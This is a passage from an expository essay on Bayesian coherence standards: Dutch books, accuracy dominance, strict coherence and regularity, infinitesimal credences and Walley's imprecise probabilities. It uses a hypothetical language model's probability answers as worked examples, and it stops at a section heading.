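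The bettor needed to know only Charlotte's credences. In every world where she has those credences, she takes the bet and loses. If that counts as a guaranteed loss, then coherence requires everyone to be certain of exactly how confident they are about everything. Mahtani finds this excessive, since people can be coherent without knowing their blood group or whether they are in love. A language model would be in Charlotte's position if it gave a claim a probability of 0.75 in one conversation and, in another, gave a probability of 0.80 to the claim that it had answered 0.75.

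An obvious repair is to include worlds where Charlotte has different credences, because the bet wins in those worlds. Briggs proposed something similar in 2009. Mahtani argues that, on the ordinary meaning of "possible world", this repair would also defeat the betting argument for revising beliefs in the standard way on new evidence, an argument Mahtani wants to leave open.

Mahtani's own proposal is based on a textbook definition of logical consistency. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but not inconsistent, because the sentence would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Someone who also believes that some pencil is not a fish is inconsistent, because no meanings of "pencils" and "fish" make both sentences true. Mahtani likewise counts credences as incoherent only if some set of acceptable bets loses under every interpretation of the non-logical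 words. Logical words, such as "not" and "all", keep their usual meanings.

The rain pair fails this test. Whatever "it will rain in the town tomorrow" means, either that sentence or its negation is true, so the model still loses its 0.05. Charlotte passes because she would not lose if "credence" meant half-credence, a number half the size of her real credence. Her half-credence in London's being a capital is 0.375, so the sentence she bet on would be false and she would keep the 0.80.

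The proposal has an awkward consequence that Mahtani mentions in a note. "There are at least two things" contains only logical words, so no interpretation can make it false in a world like ours. A credence of 0.6 in it therefore leads to a loss under every interpretation, but it doesn't seem that coherence alone should settle whether at least two things exist.

In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust (2021) argues that the test is sometimes too lenient and that it fails to rescue Charlotte anyway. It is too lenient because some obvious connections between claims depend on non-logical words. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Someone who gave probability 0.4 to the first two claims together and 0.2 to the third would plainly be reasoning badly. But if "taller than" meant "next to", all the bets against this person might fail, so they would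 pass the test.

In Charlotte's case, Pust argues that logicians have developed logics of belief and of words like "my" and "now", and that there is no principled reason to exclude them from logic. If these words count as logical, a bettor who doesn't know what "London is a capital city" means can still see that the sentence appears twice on Charlotte's list, once with a credence of 0.75 and once inside "my credence now in this sentence is 0.75", and can then offer the losing bet. Pust compares Charlotte to someone who believes a claim and also believes that they do not believe it, and who must therefore have a false belief whatever the claim is.

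The objection about "taller than" is the more damaging, because it applies even if we accept Mahtani's boundary of logic. Pust's defence of Charlotte's loss depends on the claim that people can introspect their own credences but not their blood groups. That claim is harder to maintain for a language model whose answers may differ between conversations. Pust holds that a Dutch book reveals a fault we can discover without observing anything outside the reasoner's credences.

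### Propositional, mathematical and metaphysical possibility

Even without Charlotte, "logically possible" has several meanings, and whether the model's answers about the prime and the digit of pi pass depends on which meaning we choose. A third claim, that water is H₂O, helps distinguish the meanings further. Suppose the model gave this claim a probability of 0.95.

| What every world must respect | 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime" | 0.50 for "the 10^100th digit of pi is even" | 0.95 for "water is H₂O" |
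|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everything that pure reasoning could settle, including mathematics | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Metaphysical necessity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Propositional logic is too weak to catch some obvious errors. The model could give 0.60 to both "2^32 + 1 is prime" and "2^32 + 1 is divisible by 641". Anyone who knows what "prime" means can see that these claims exclude each other, so their credences should not sum to more than 1. But propositional logic treats the two sentences as unrelated, so it allows a world in which both are true.

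If the worlds must respect mathematics, a bettor can sell the model the bet on the prime for 0.60, and the model will get nothing back in any world. A credence of 0 also dominates the model's answer, with a Brier score of 0 against 0.36 in every world. For the digit of pi, a Dutch book exists against the model's 0.50, and a credence of either 0 or 1 dominates it, but nobody knows which one, or which side to bet on. Plain coherence therefore allows uncertainty about the weather but not about mathematics. For mathematical claims, it gives the same verdicts as the standard that counts only the actual world, since a mathematical truth holds in every world on the list.

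Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could have been. Most philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although it took chemistry to discover its composition. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Smithies finds logical possibility too narrow as a guide to rationality, because it leaves out arithmetic, and metaphysical possibility too broad. Nobody was irrational for doubting the composition of water before the experiments. The word "actually" makes the problem worse, because it always refers to our own world. If it rained yesterday, then "it actually rained yesterday" is true in every metaphysically possible world, so coherence across those worlds would require certainty about yesterday's weather and every other fact.

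The philosopher David Chalmers offers the reading in the middle row of the table, where the worlds are the complete descriptions of reality that ideal reasoning could not conclusively rule out without observation. Pust's view of Dutch books is similar. Both views avoid the chemistry problem, but the model's answers about mathematics are still incoherent under them.

Mahtani now doubts that any of these choices can be defended without circularity. In a 2020 paper, Mahtani argues that we reject the metaphysical reading because it classes as irrational some people who seem perfectly rational, such as someone who doubts that George Orwell is Eric Blair. But then we are choosing the reading based on our opinions about who is rational, so we can't use the resulting theorem to prove those opinions. Mahtani concludes that neither Dutch books nor accuracy dominance can justify any principle of rationality.

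This is a good objection to treating the theorems as proofs that need no prior assumptions. It matters less if we have already decided what a reasoner should be able to work out and want to know which credences are compatible with that. The disagreement also covers only certain claims. The rain pair, for example, fails on every reading in the table and on Mahtani's interpretations.

### Is omniscience an ideal?

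Plain coherence demands some form of logical omniscience on every reading in the table. Even the propositional reading requires certainty about tautologies too long for anyone to read, aside from the difficulty of computing them. Smithies accepts this and argues that logical omniscience belongs to an ideal of rationality that people can approach but never reach.

Richard Foley objected in 1993 that knowing all the facts is also an ideal, so if every gap in our logical knowledge is a departure from ideal rationality, every gap in our knowledge of the weather should be one too. Smithies answers with an example from Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that grizzly cubs mean danger for anyone nearby, but she never concludes that she is in danger. Cherry knows the same about grizzly cubs, but doesn't know that one is near Kelly. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen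 argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's would result in logical omniscience, whereas Cherry could reason perfectly and still not know where the bear was.

The other common objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Smithies replies that some people with delusions can't stop believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, yet we still call the belief irrational. In Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort", so we can judge a performance by a standard that the performer can't meet.

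What should we expect from reasoners who fall short of this standard? Christensen describes proving a complicated theorem, checking the proof several times, and then declining to bet a house against a nickel that it is right. Smithies says that ideal standards favour taking the bet and ordinary standards favour refusing it, because ordinary standards exclude options we couldn't reach by good enough reasoning.

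Ordinary rationality depends on more than how close someone's credences are to the ideal ones. Suppose someone is given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can only guess which are which. A lucky guesser would be closer to the ideal than someone who gave 0.5 to every item, but giving 0.5 shows better reasoning. Smithies therefore measures how closely someone approaches the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind their credences.

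This gives sensible results for the model's two mathematical answers. No available reasoning would improve on 0.50 for the digit of pi, but a little division would have shown that 2^32 + 1 is not prime, so 0.60 was careless if the model could do the division. Both answers are failures under the betting and accuracy theorems, however, so the distinction between them rests entirely on a separate judgement about what the model could have worked out. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed making that judgement part of the standard itself, by requiring a person to be certain only of the logical truths they know to be logical truths.

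Smithies's ideal is also hard to use when a model is unsure of its own work. A user who wants to rely on a long proof needs to know how likely it is to contain a mistake. The ideal credence in the theorem is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if the theorem is false, but knowing this doesn't help the user judge whether the model's answer of 0.90 was too confident, given how carefully it had checked.

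## Strict coherence: no risk of loss without a chance of gain

Plain coherence permits the model's answer that a magnitude-8 earthquake in Paris tomorrow has probability exactly 0. But if the model uses that probability to price bets, it will give away a bet that pays the holder 1 if the earthquake happens. The model then loses 1 if there is an earthquake and gains nothing if there isn't, so it would do better to refuse.

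Strict coherence forbids ordinary Dutch books and also weak ones like this, in which the model can lose but never gain. It also rules out a credence of 1, since a model that was certain there would be no earthquake would pay 1 for a bet that could never return more than 1. At a credence of one in a million, the model would charge 0.000001 for the earthquake bet and keep that sum if there were no earthquake in Paris. Strict coherence requires only this chance of gain, so a credence of one in a trillion would satisfy it equally well.

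The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed the standard in 1955 and called it coherence. Kemeny called it strict fairness, according to Ian Hacking's *Discussion* (1968). The current name, strict coherence, comes from Rudolf Carnap.

### The Shimony–Kemeny theorem

When there are finitely many worlds, strict coherence is plain coherence plus regularity, the rule that every claim true in at least one world must have a credence above 0. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, credits Shimony with the argument that strict coherence requires regularity, and Kemeny with the argument that regularity is enough. Kemeny, in the abstract of *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), calls the extra axiom "highly controversial".

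The proof is short if the reasoner has a credence in every claim about the worlds, including the claim, for each world, that it is the actual one. If some possible claim has credence 0, a bettor can get a bet on it from the reasoner for nothing, as in the Paris example, so the reasoner is not strictly coherent.

Now suppose that the reasoner is plainly coherent and that every possible claim has a positive credence. De Finetti's theorem supplies a weight for each world, and each weight is the reasoner's credence that this world is the actual one. All the weights u₁, …, uₙ are therefore above 0. Whatever stakes the bettor picks, the reasoner's gains g₁, …, gₙ in the n worlds have a weighted average of zero:

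u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + uₙgₙ = 0.

If one of the gains is negative, another must be positive to balance it, so any set of bets that can lose can also win.

### Claims that nobody has priced

Looking for zeros among a language model's answers is not enough to test for strict coherence, because the model has answered only the questions that people have put to it. In *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a 2018 blog post, Pettigrew considers someone who is exactly as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be both rainy and hot. Suppose both credences are 0.50. Neither is 0, but together they imply a credence of 0 that tomorrow will be rainy and not hot, even though the person has not stated a credence in that claim.

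A bettor can exploit this using only the two stated credences. The person sells a bet on rain for £5 and buys a bet on "rainy and hot" for £5, so the prices cancel out. Each bet pays £10 if it wins.

| Tomorrow's weather | Paid out on the rain bet | Received on the "rainy and hot" bet | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and hot | £10 | £10 | £0 |
| Rainy, not hot | £10 | £0 | −£10 |
| Not rainy | £0 | £0 | £0 |

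Pettigrew concludes that regularity must also cover combinations that have no stated credence. It must be possible to extend the stated credences to every combination of the claims so that each possible combination has a credence above 0. Pettigrew proves that if no such extension exists, some set of bets on the claims that already have credences is a weak Dutch book.

The proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem, in which the coherent credences form a solid with the possible worlds at its corners. Strictly coherent credences lie inside the solid, and credences on its surface are coherent but open to a weak Dutch book. If the credences lie on a flat face, the direction perpendicular to that face gives the stakes for the weak Dutch book. The reasoner breaks even in the worlds at the corners of that face and loses in all the others.

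Strict coherence often rules out little more than plain coherence does. If a reasoner has a credence of 0.70 in rain and 0.60 in strong wind, plain coherence allows any credence from 0.30 to 0.60 in both together. Strict coherence excludes only the two endpoints, because 0.60 would mean zero credence in wind without rain, and 0.30 would mean zero credence in a day with neither.

### Learning after a zero

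The best argument for regularity is that conditioning, the standard way to revise credences on new evidence, can never raise a credence of 0. After learning B, the reasoner's new credence in A is its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. If its old credence in A was 0, so was its old credence in "A and B", and its new credence in A is 0 whatever B was. Suppose seismographs produce readings that are 100 million times more likely if Paris is having an earthquake than if it isn't. A model that began with a credence of one in a million in the earthquake would move to about 0.99, while one that began at 0 would stay there. The philosopher David Lewis complained that such a reasoner "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

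If the model learned directly that the earthquake had happened, the trouble would be worse. It would have to divide by its old credence in the earthquake, which was 0, so the formula would give it no credences about anything.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, answers both complaints by rejecting the formula. Karl Popper and others treated conditional credences as basic, so that a reasoner can have one even where the formula would require dividing by zero. The model could then have credence 0 in the earthquake and still have credence 0.90 that buildings will collapse if it happens. It could also come to believe something it had given credence 0, provided it had also given credence 0 to what it learned. A defender of regularity might object that nobody ever observes anything with credence 0. Easwaran replies that if nobody could ever have such evidence, a reasoner who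 wouldn't respond to it isn't being stubborn.

That answer is good for claims about infinitely precise quantities, which no instrument could confirm, but poor for the earthquake. The model would probably learn of the earthquake from a news report, and because hoaxes happen, any sensible model would already give such a report a small positive credence. After reading it, the model would still have credence 0 in the earthquake and would conclude that the report was false. Popper's approach doesn't help here, because the old formula works when the evidence had a positive credence.

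### Free bets

Brian Skyrms also defended regularity, relying on the weak Dutch book itself. At a credence of 0, the size of the payoff makes no difference, so the model would give away a bet that paid a billion if the earthquake happened.

Easwaran replies that a reasoner should buy a bet below its price and sell above it, but need not trade at exactly that price. An ordinary Dutch book still works under this rule, since a model that buys the two rain bets for 0.69 and 0.34 instead of 0.70 and 0.35 still pays 1.03 for a guaranteed return of 1. But the model can now avoid the weak Dutch book. At a price of exactly 0 for the earthquake bet, expected gain favors neither choice, and the model can refuse because it might lose and can't win. Any price above 0 gives it something to gain.

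So the betting argument for strict coherence is weaker than the one for plain coherence, since it depends on what a reasoner does at a single point. But the reply doesn't remove most of the recklessness, because a model with credence 0 would still sell the billion bet for a penny. So would a strictly coherent model whose credence was one in a thousand trillion, since it would value the bet at a millionth of a unit. In a similar example from Timothy Williamson, someone certain of a claim should accept a penny in exchange for being tortured if it is false. Easwaran says that someone whose credence was close enough to 1 should accept the penny too. If we want models to be careful about disasters, we need them to get small probabilities roughly right, and strict coherence only requires those probabilities to be above zero.

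The argument from accuracy doesn't help either, since no rival dominates the model's answer of 0.

Some mathematicians think that weak Dutch books are harmless, judged by the reasoner's own credences. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, report a proof that a plainly coherent reasoner facing a weak Dutch book gives probability zero to losing money on it, a result they call "very reassuring". This follows from the weighted average above. If none of the gains is positive and they average zero, every world with a positive weight must have a gain of zero, so losses can occur only in worlds with weight zero. In Pettigrew's example, the person loses only if tomorrow is rainy and not hot, and their credences give that probability zero.

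Whether it is reassuring depends on what we wanted from the standard. The rain pair was defective because the model's own prices conflicted, but there is no such conflict in the Paris answer. The model values the earthquake bet at 0, sells it for 0 and expects no loss. Someone who thinks coherence is only about conflicts between beliefs can stop there. But someone who suspects that the zero is a mistake learns nothing from a calculation that takes the zero as its starting point. A user deciding whether to rely on the model is in the second position. (With an interval of prices instead of a single price, the reassurance is weaker still, because only the lower end of the interval for a loss has to be zero.)

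An examiner also has to check whether a model that answers "0 per cent" is rounding. Asking for the odds as "one in how many?" could show that an apparent violation is only a small probability.

### Too many possibilities

Hájek's main objection is that regularity is impossible to satisfy when there are enough possibilities. Suppose we throw an infinitely fine dart at a board, and it is equally likely to hit any two parts of the same size. It could land on any point, so regularity requires a positive credence for every point.

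Since the credences of separate outcomes can't total more than 1, at most two outcomes can have credences of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive credence is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so we could list every outcome with positive credence by starting with those at 1/2 or more, then adding those at 1/3 or more, and continuing in the same way. But the points on a dartboard are uncountable, which means that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all, and nearly all of them must get credence 0.

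The problem can arise for a single claim. The vertical line that divides the board in half lies inside a strip one-thousandth as wide as the board, so the credence in hitting that line can't exceed 1/1,000. The line also lies inside a strip one-millionth as wide, and we can keep narrowing the strip for ever, so no positive credence is small enough. Likewise, the credence that a fair coin tossed for ever will always land heads has to be below 1/2ⁿ for every n. Easwaran adds a more realistic case, the claim that some physical constant has one exact value within the range that experiments still allow.

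Hájek answers the objection that infinitely fine darts don't exist by saying that a rational person might think they could, and that a theory of credence should have room for that person. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, writes that we might treat such outcomes as impossible for all practical purposes, yet it seems odd to lose the distinction between the possible and the impossible even in theory.

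Shimony preferred finite settings. Even with a list of outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, a strictly coherent reasoner has to put most of its credence on a few of them, because equal positive credences would eventually add up to more than 1. If the standard is restricted to finitely many worlds, the theorem about uncountable sets no longer applies, and most questions that people ask a language model would still be covered. The restriction doesn't entirely solve the problem of the dart. A model asked only about the central line could answer "one in a billion", but if it were then asked about a strip around that line, a trillionth of the board's width, it would have to give the strip at least as much credence. That would be a thousand times too much if no part of the board is favoured.

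### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis and Skyrms both suggested in 1980 that credences need not be ordinary numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown how to add infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, and every other fraction 1/n. This is consistent because some ordinary small number meets any finite selection of these requirements. A theorem of logic then guarantees a number system, the hyperreal numbers, in which a single number meets all of them and the usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing still hold. The central line could have an infinitesimal credence, which would be positive but smaller than the credence of every strip around it.

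Mancosu and Massas note that newer theories of infinitesimal probability have revived the debate about regularity. The best-known objection is Williamson's 2007 argument, in which a fair coin is tossed once a second forever and a second fair coin starts being tossed, at the same rate, one second later. Let x be the credence that the first coin always lands heads.

- The second coin's tosses form the same kind of sequence, so its credence for always landing heads should also be x.
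- After the first second, both coins are tossed at the same moments. The credence that the first coin lands heads on all its later tosses should therefore be x as well.
- For the first coin always to land heads, it must also land heads on its first toss, which has probability 1/2. So x = x/2.

The only solution is x = 0, even if x can be a hyperreal number, so defenders of infinitesimals have to reject one of the first two steps. In *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, Howson (2019) says that Williamson was wrong to treat the events as having the same structure, and argues that a version without this assumption also fails.

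But if we reject a step, the credence depends on when the tossing starts or on which coin we toss. The problem also arises beyond coins. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* proves that regular probabilities, even those that include infinitesimals, can change when we move a set of outcomes without altering its shape. For example, we could mark a point on the rim of a wheel, then another point one radian further round, and so on forever. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. If we rotate the set by one radian, each mark lands on the next, and the result is the original set without its first mark. Regularity gives the missing mark a positive credence, so the rotated set must be less probable than the original. But if the wheel is fair, rotating a set should not change its probability.

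Easwaran objects that no physical reasoner could have infinitesimal credences in ordinary claims. A reasoner's credences depend on its physical state, and physics describes that state with ordinary real numbers. Something would therefore have to convert those real numbers into a particular infinitesimal. We can't prove from the standard axioms of set theory that any such conversion exists unless we add the axiom of choice, which implies that certain sets exist but gives no way to construct them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between a brain and its beliefs is that complicated. His argument sharpens Hájek's older complaint that we could never say which infinitesimal somebody's credence was. Easwaran concedes that the argument would fail if physical quantities turned out to be hyperreal.

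A simpler system may serve the same purpose. Kemeny discussed giving a reasoner an ordered list of probability assignments, in which every possible claim gets a positive probability from at least one assignment. The first assignment on the model's list might give the Paris earthquake probability 0, and the second might divide its probability among different kinds of earthquake. If the model learned that the earthquake had happened, it would discard the first assignment and use the second. A computer could easily store such a list. Easwaran thinks it is largely a matter of terminology whether this counts as saving regularity.

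None of these devices solves the problem raised by the news report, however. Easwaran points out that an infinitesimal credence can grow to an ordinary size only when the reasoner learns something that also had an infinitesimal credence. The same is true of a claim that gets 0 in the first assignment on a list. A model with an infinitesimal credence in the earthquake would be strictly coherent but would still dismiss every report of it as a hoax. The argument from learning supports an ordinary positive credence in claims like this one.

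We can also do without infinitesimals. If their purpose is to show that hitting the central line is likelier than a contradiction, we can say so without numbers, because hitting the line is possible and the contradiction is not. De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran all suggested ranking claims by such facts as well as by credence. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) gives a counterexample to their proposals, which correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but get some other rankings wrong.

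### When is certainty allowed?

Regularity, like plain coherence, depends on which worlds are on the list. If the list contains every logically possible world, a reasoner must never be certain of anything except logical truths. This seems too strict. Tang lists several counterexamples, some from Hájek. It seems rational to be certain that you exist, although logic doesn't guarantee it. A being who knew everything would be certain of yesterday's weather without being irrational.

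Tang also finds a gap in Shimony's argument. Shimony assumed that if a claim could be false, someone certain of it could lose a bet on it. But you can't lose a bet that you exist, because you have to exist to make it. Tang therefore proposes that a reasoner may be certain of a claim only if pure reasoning rules out the reasoner being certain of it and wrong. This rule allows certainty about your own existence and still forbids a credence of 0 in the Paris earthquake, but the dartboard remains a problem for it.

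Ordinary learning causes a similar difficulty. A model that conditions on a report that it rained yesterday gives credence 1 to the claim that the report arrived, and logic doesn't guarantee that either. We could require the model never to become fully certain of its evidence, or we could remove worlds from the list as evidence excludes them. The second option needs some test of what the evidence has excluded other than the model's giving it credence 0. Tang notes that if credence 0 were enough to exclude a claim, nobody could violate regularity, and the model's Paris answer would pass automatically.

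### Knowing which claims are contradictions

Plain coherence requires a credence of 0 for every contradiction. Strict coherence adds that nothing else may have a credence of 0. So if a strictly coherent reasoner had a credence in every claim, the claims with credence 0 would be a complete and correct list of the contradictions.

A plainly coherent reasoner needs to know less than a strictly coherent one. In propositional logic, it could pick one world, say the one where every simple sentence is false, and give credence 1 to whatever is true there and 0 to everything else. To assign a credence to a long compound sentence, it would only have to work out whether the sentence is true in that world. It would be safe from sure loss because all its weight would be on one world. But it would be absurdly dogmatic, and it would never find out whether a sentence it gave 0 was false in every world or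 only in that one.

Strict coherence also rules out bets that risk a loss without a chance of gain. The reasoner must give a sentence credence 0 if no possible world makes it true and more than 0 if some world does, so it has to know which is the case before assigning a credence. Consider four claims about tomorrow: rain or wind; rain or no wind; no rain or wind; no rain or no wind. Any three of them can be true together, but all four can't. These claims are built from two simple sentences, so we can check this by going through four worlds. With 300 simple sentences, there are more worlds than atoms in the observable universe. Deciding whether any of them makes a compound sentence true is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem for computers. Assigning a tiny positive credence when unsure doesn't avoid the problem, because if the sentence turns out to be a contradiction,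 that credence exposes the reasoner to an ordinary Dutch book.

Whether strict coherence allows the model's 0.60 probability that 2^32 + 1 is prime depends on the list of possible worlds. If the list includes only worlds consistent with mathematics, strict coherence rules out the 0.60, just as plain coherence does. If it includes every world consistent with propositional logic, strict coherence allows the 0.60 but forbids 0, even after the model divides by 641 and finds no remainder, because the number is still prime in some world on the list. To allow doubt before the division and certainty after it, we need a list that gets shorter as the reasoner works things out.

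## Imprecise probabilities: separate buying and selling prices

Plain and strict coherence both require a single price for each bet. The imaginary model's answer about the firm's survival, 0.2 to 0.6, gives a highest buying price of 0.2 and a lowest selling price of 0.6. Philosophers and statisticians call such intervals imprecise probabilities, and Peter Williams in 1975 and Peter Walley in 1991 extended coherence to reasoners who use them.

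### Why drop the single price?

A reasoner with a single price for a bet should be willing to buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. If its credence in the firm's survival is 0.40, it should be glad to buy the bet for 0.39 and sell it for 0.41, even if it knows only the firm's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why anyone's credence that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001.

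A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads on about half of several hundred tosses will give heads 0.5 on the next toss. Someone who knows nothing about another coin's bias may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. With intervals, the familiar coin can get exactly 0.5 and the unknown coin a range as wide as 0 to 1. Defenders of single credences reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. If every bias of the unknown coin seems equally likely, seeing one head raises the credence in a second to 2/3, while one more head hardly changes the credence for the familiar coin. This is a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't explain why people might prefer to bet on the familiar coin, since both bets have the same expected gain.

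Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single credences justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. With intervals, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has 0 to 2/3, while "blue or yellow" has exactly 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3 to 1. Someone who judges each bet by the lower end of its interval will make both of the popular choices. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer the less flattering explanation that people treat the odds as something the other party could manipulate.

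Williams and Walley start from the bets a reasoner accepts and derive prices from them. *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the approach with Alice, who is considering bets on a coin. She must accept every bet that can't lose and refuse every bet that is sure to lose. As in de Finetti's set-up, the bets she accepts can be combined at any stakes. If she knows the coin is fair, she can buy or sell a bet on heads at the same price, 0.5. If she knows nothing about it, she may refuse every bet that could lose, which gives her a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1. She can also take any position between these two.

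### Avoiding sure loss and coherence

Suppose that in separate conversations the model will pay up to 0.55 for a bet on the firm's survival and up to 0.50 for a bet on its failure. A bettor can sell the model both bets for 1.05, and the model will get back 1 whether or not the firm survives. Walley's minimum requirement, avoiding sure loss, rules out these buying prices. It also rules out selling prices for the two bets that add up to less than 1.

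Now suppose the model gives survival 0.2 to 0.6 and failure 0.3 to 0.9. Its highest buying prices add up to 0.5 and its lowest selling prices to 1.5, so nobody can profit for certain. But its prices are still inconsistent. Selling the survival bet for 0.6 gains the model 0.6 if the firm fails and loses it 0.4 if the firm survives. Buying the failure bet for 0.4 would have the same results, so the model's highest buying price for that bet should be at least 0.4, not 0.3. Similarly, buying the survival bet for 0.2 is equivalent to selling the failure bet for 0.8, so its lowest selling price for the failure bet should be at most 0.8, not 0.9.

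Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, rules out this mismatch. The test lets a bettor reverse one of the reasoner's prices, for instance by making the model sell the failure bet for 0.3, its highest buying price. If the model also sells the survival bet for 0.6, it collects 0.9 and pays out 1. The model never agreed to sell the failure bet for 0.3, so it isn't at risk of losing this 0.1, but the calculation shows that its buying price for the failure bet is 0.1 lower than its other prices imply.

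The correction is to replace 0.3–0.9 with 0.4–0.8. Walley calls this kind of correction natural extension. It tightens each interval only as far as the other prices require, and it supplies intervals for claims that the reasoner hasn't priced. For example, if the model gives the firm's survival 0.2 to 0.6 and a rise in interest rates 0.5 to 0.7, natural extension gives 0 to 0.6 for both happening and 0.5 to 1 for at least one of them. These intervals are wide because the model's prices don't specify how interest rates affect the firm, and narrowing them would involve a guess about that.

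### Intervals as sets of probabilities

We can also think of an interval as a summary of many single credences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates Walley's result that intervals avoid sure loss exactly when at least one coherent assignment of single credences fits inside all of them. Buying prices of 0.55 for survival and 0.50 for failure would require a credence in survival of at least 0.55 and at most 0.50, which is impossible. The intervals 0.2–0.6 for survival and 0.3–0.9 for failure allow any credence in survival from 0.2 to 0.6.

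Corsato and colleagues explain that coherence requires more. By the envelope theorem, intervals are coherent exactly when some set of coherent assignments has the ends of each claim's interval as its lowest and highest values for that claim. If credences in survival run from 0.2 to 0.6, credences in failure run from 0.4 to 0.8. An interval of 0.3 to 0.9 for failure is therefore incoherent, because no assignment in the set gives failure either value. Natural extension finds the lowest and highest credence in a claim among all the assignments that fit the stated prices.

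Philosophers sometimes compare a set of probability assignments to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. The set contains more information than a list of intervals. For example, a model could give two firms the same range of survival probabilities, 0.2 to 0.6, while every assignment in its set makes the first firm at least as likely to survive as the second. The intervals alone would not show that ranking.

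Even a full list of prices can fail to show that advisers agree two events are independent. Suppose two advisers agree that two firms' fates are independent, but one gives each firm a 1/3 chance of survival and the other gives each 2/3. The probability that both firms survive is 1/9 for the first adviser and 4/9 for the second. Averaging their opinions gives each firm a 1/2 chance, but it gives 5/18 for both surviving, when independence would require 1/4. The firms' fates are therefore linked under the average, although neither adviser thinks they are. A set containing only the two advisers' opinions would preserve their agreement. But adding the average to this set wouldn't change the price of any bet, because an average is never below the lowest opinion or above the highest. Benavoli and colleagues prove that coherent betting behaviour corresponds one-to-one with sets that already contain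 all such averages, so a bettor can't detect the advisers' agreement from the prices.

### Weak Dutch books for intervals

Corsato and colleagues also extend strict coherence to intervals. They prove that a strictly coherent reasoner's interval must have a lower end above 0 for every claim that is true in at least one world. The reasoner therefore cannot give any such claim the interval from 0 to 1, which represents total ignorance.

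Strictness also forbids some intervals that look harmless. If the model will pay up to 0.2 for a bet on the firm surviving five years, it must pay more than 0.2 for a bet on the firm surviving four years, because the firm might fail in its fifth year and the price of a bet on that must also be above 0. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig show in *Weak Dutch Books versus Strict Consistency* that this rule is equivalent to requiring positive lower ends when the reasoner has a price for every combination of claims. Intervals don't solve the problem of the infinitely fine dart, so strictness still works only if there are few enough separate outcomes to list.

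The argument against total ignorance is weaker than the argument against the model's earthquake answer. A reasoner with an interval of 0 to 1 will accept a bet only for free and sell it only for 1, so it can't lose on any bet it has agreed to. The weak Dutch book arises only if we reverse a price and make the reasoner sell for 0 a bet that it offered only to receive for 0. Reversing a price was informative when it revealed a conflict with the model's other prices, but here there may be no other prices. If we count only the bets that a reasoner has accepted, an interval from 0 to one in a million for the Paris earthquake avoids a weak Dutch book. The model's original answer of exactly 0 still doesn't, because the model would give the bet away.

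### Ignorance that evidence cannot remove

A model could assign the interval from 0 to 1 to every claim about tomorrow's events and pass Walley's tests of sure loss and coherence, but its answers would be useless. Passing these tests is therefore no evidence that a model's intervals are informative, and a developer who rewarded a model only for passing them would encourage wider intervals.

Worse, such a model couldn't learn in the standard way, which is to revise every credence in the set by conditioning. Suppose the firm wins a contract, and this news is nine times as likely if the firm will survive as if it won't. Later the firm wins two more contracts, each providing independent evidence of the same strength.

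| Initial interval for survival | After one contract | After three contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.999 | 0.88 to 0.99999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row never changes because the set includes every credence from 0 to 1. The evidence doesn't move the credences of 0 and 1, and the credences in between still fill the range after updating. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance and noted that intervals slightly narrower than 0 to 1 can lead to reasonable conclusions, as in the middle row. Susanna Rinard argues that the interval from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Other researchers would change the learning rule so that a reasoner discards any credences that made the evidence seem extremely unlikely.

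As with single credences, learning is a better reason to avoid 0 than the weak Dutch book is. But any lower end above 0 satisfies strictness, so strictness doesn't determine how wide an interval should be.

An interval also replaces one precise number with two. If 0.40 was too exact for the firm, it is unclear why 0.2 and 0.6 are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry answers on practical grounds that we should use the simplest description of belief that is adequate for the task. That seems fair for a language model, because its user may need to know that the model's evidence is thin but will rarely care whether the lower end is 0.20 or 0.21.

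### Elga's two bets

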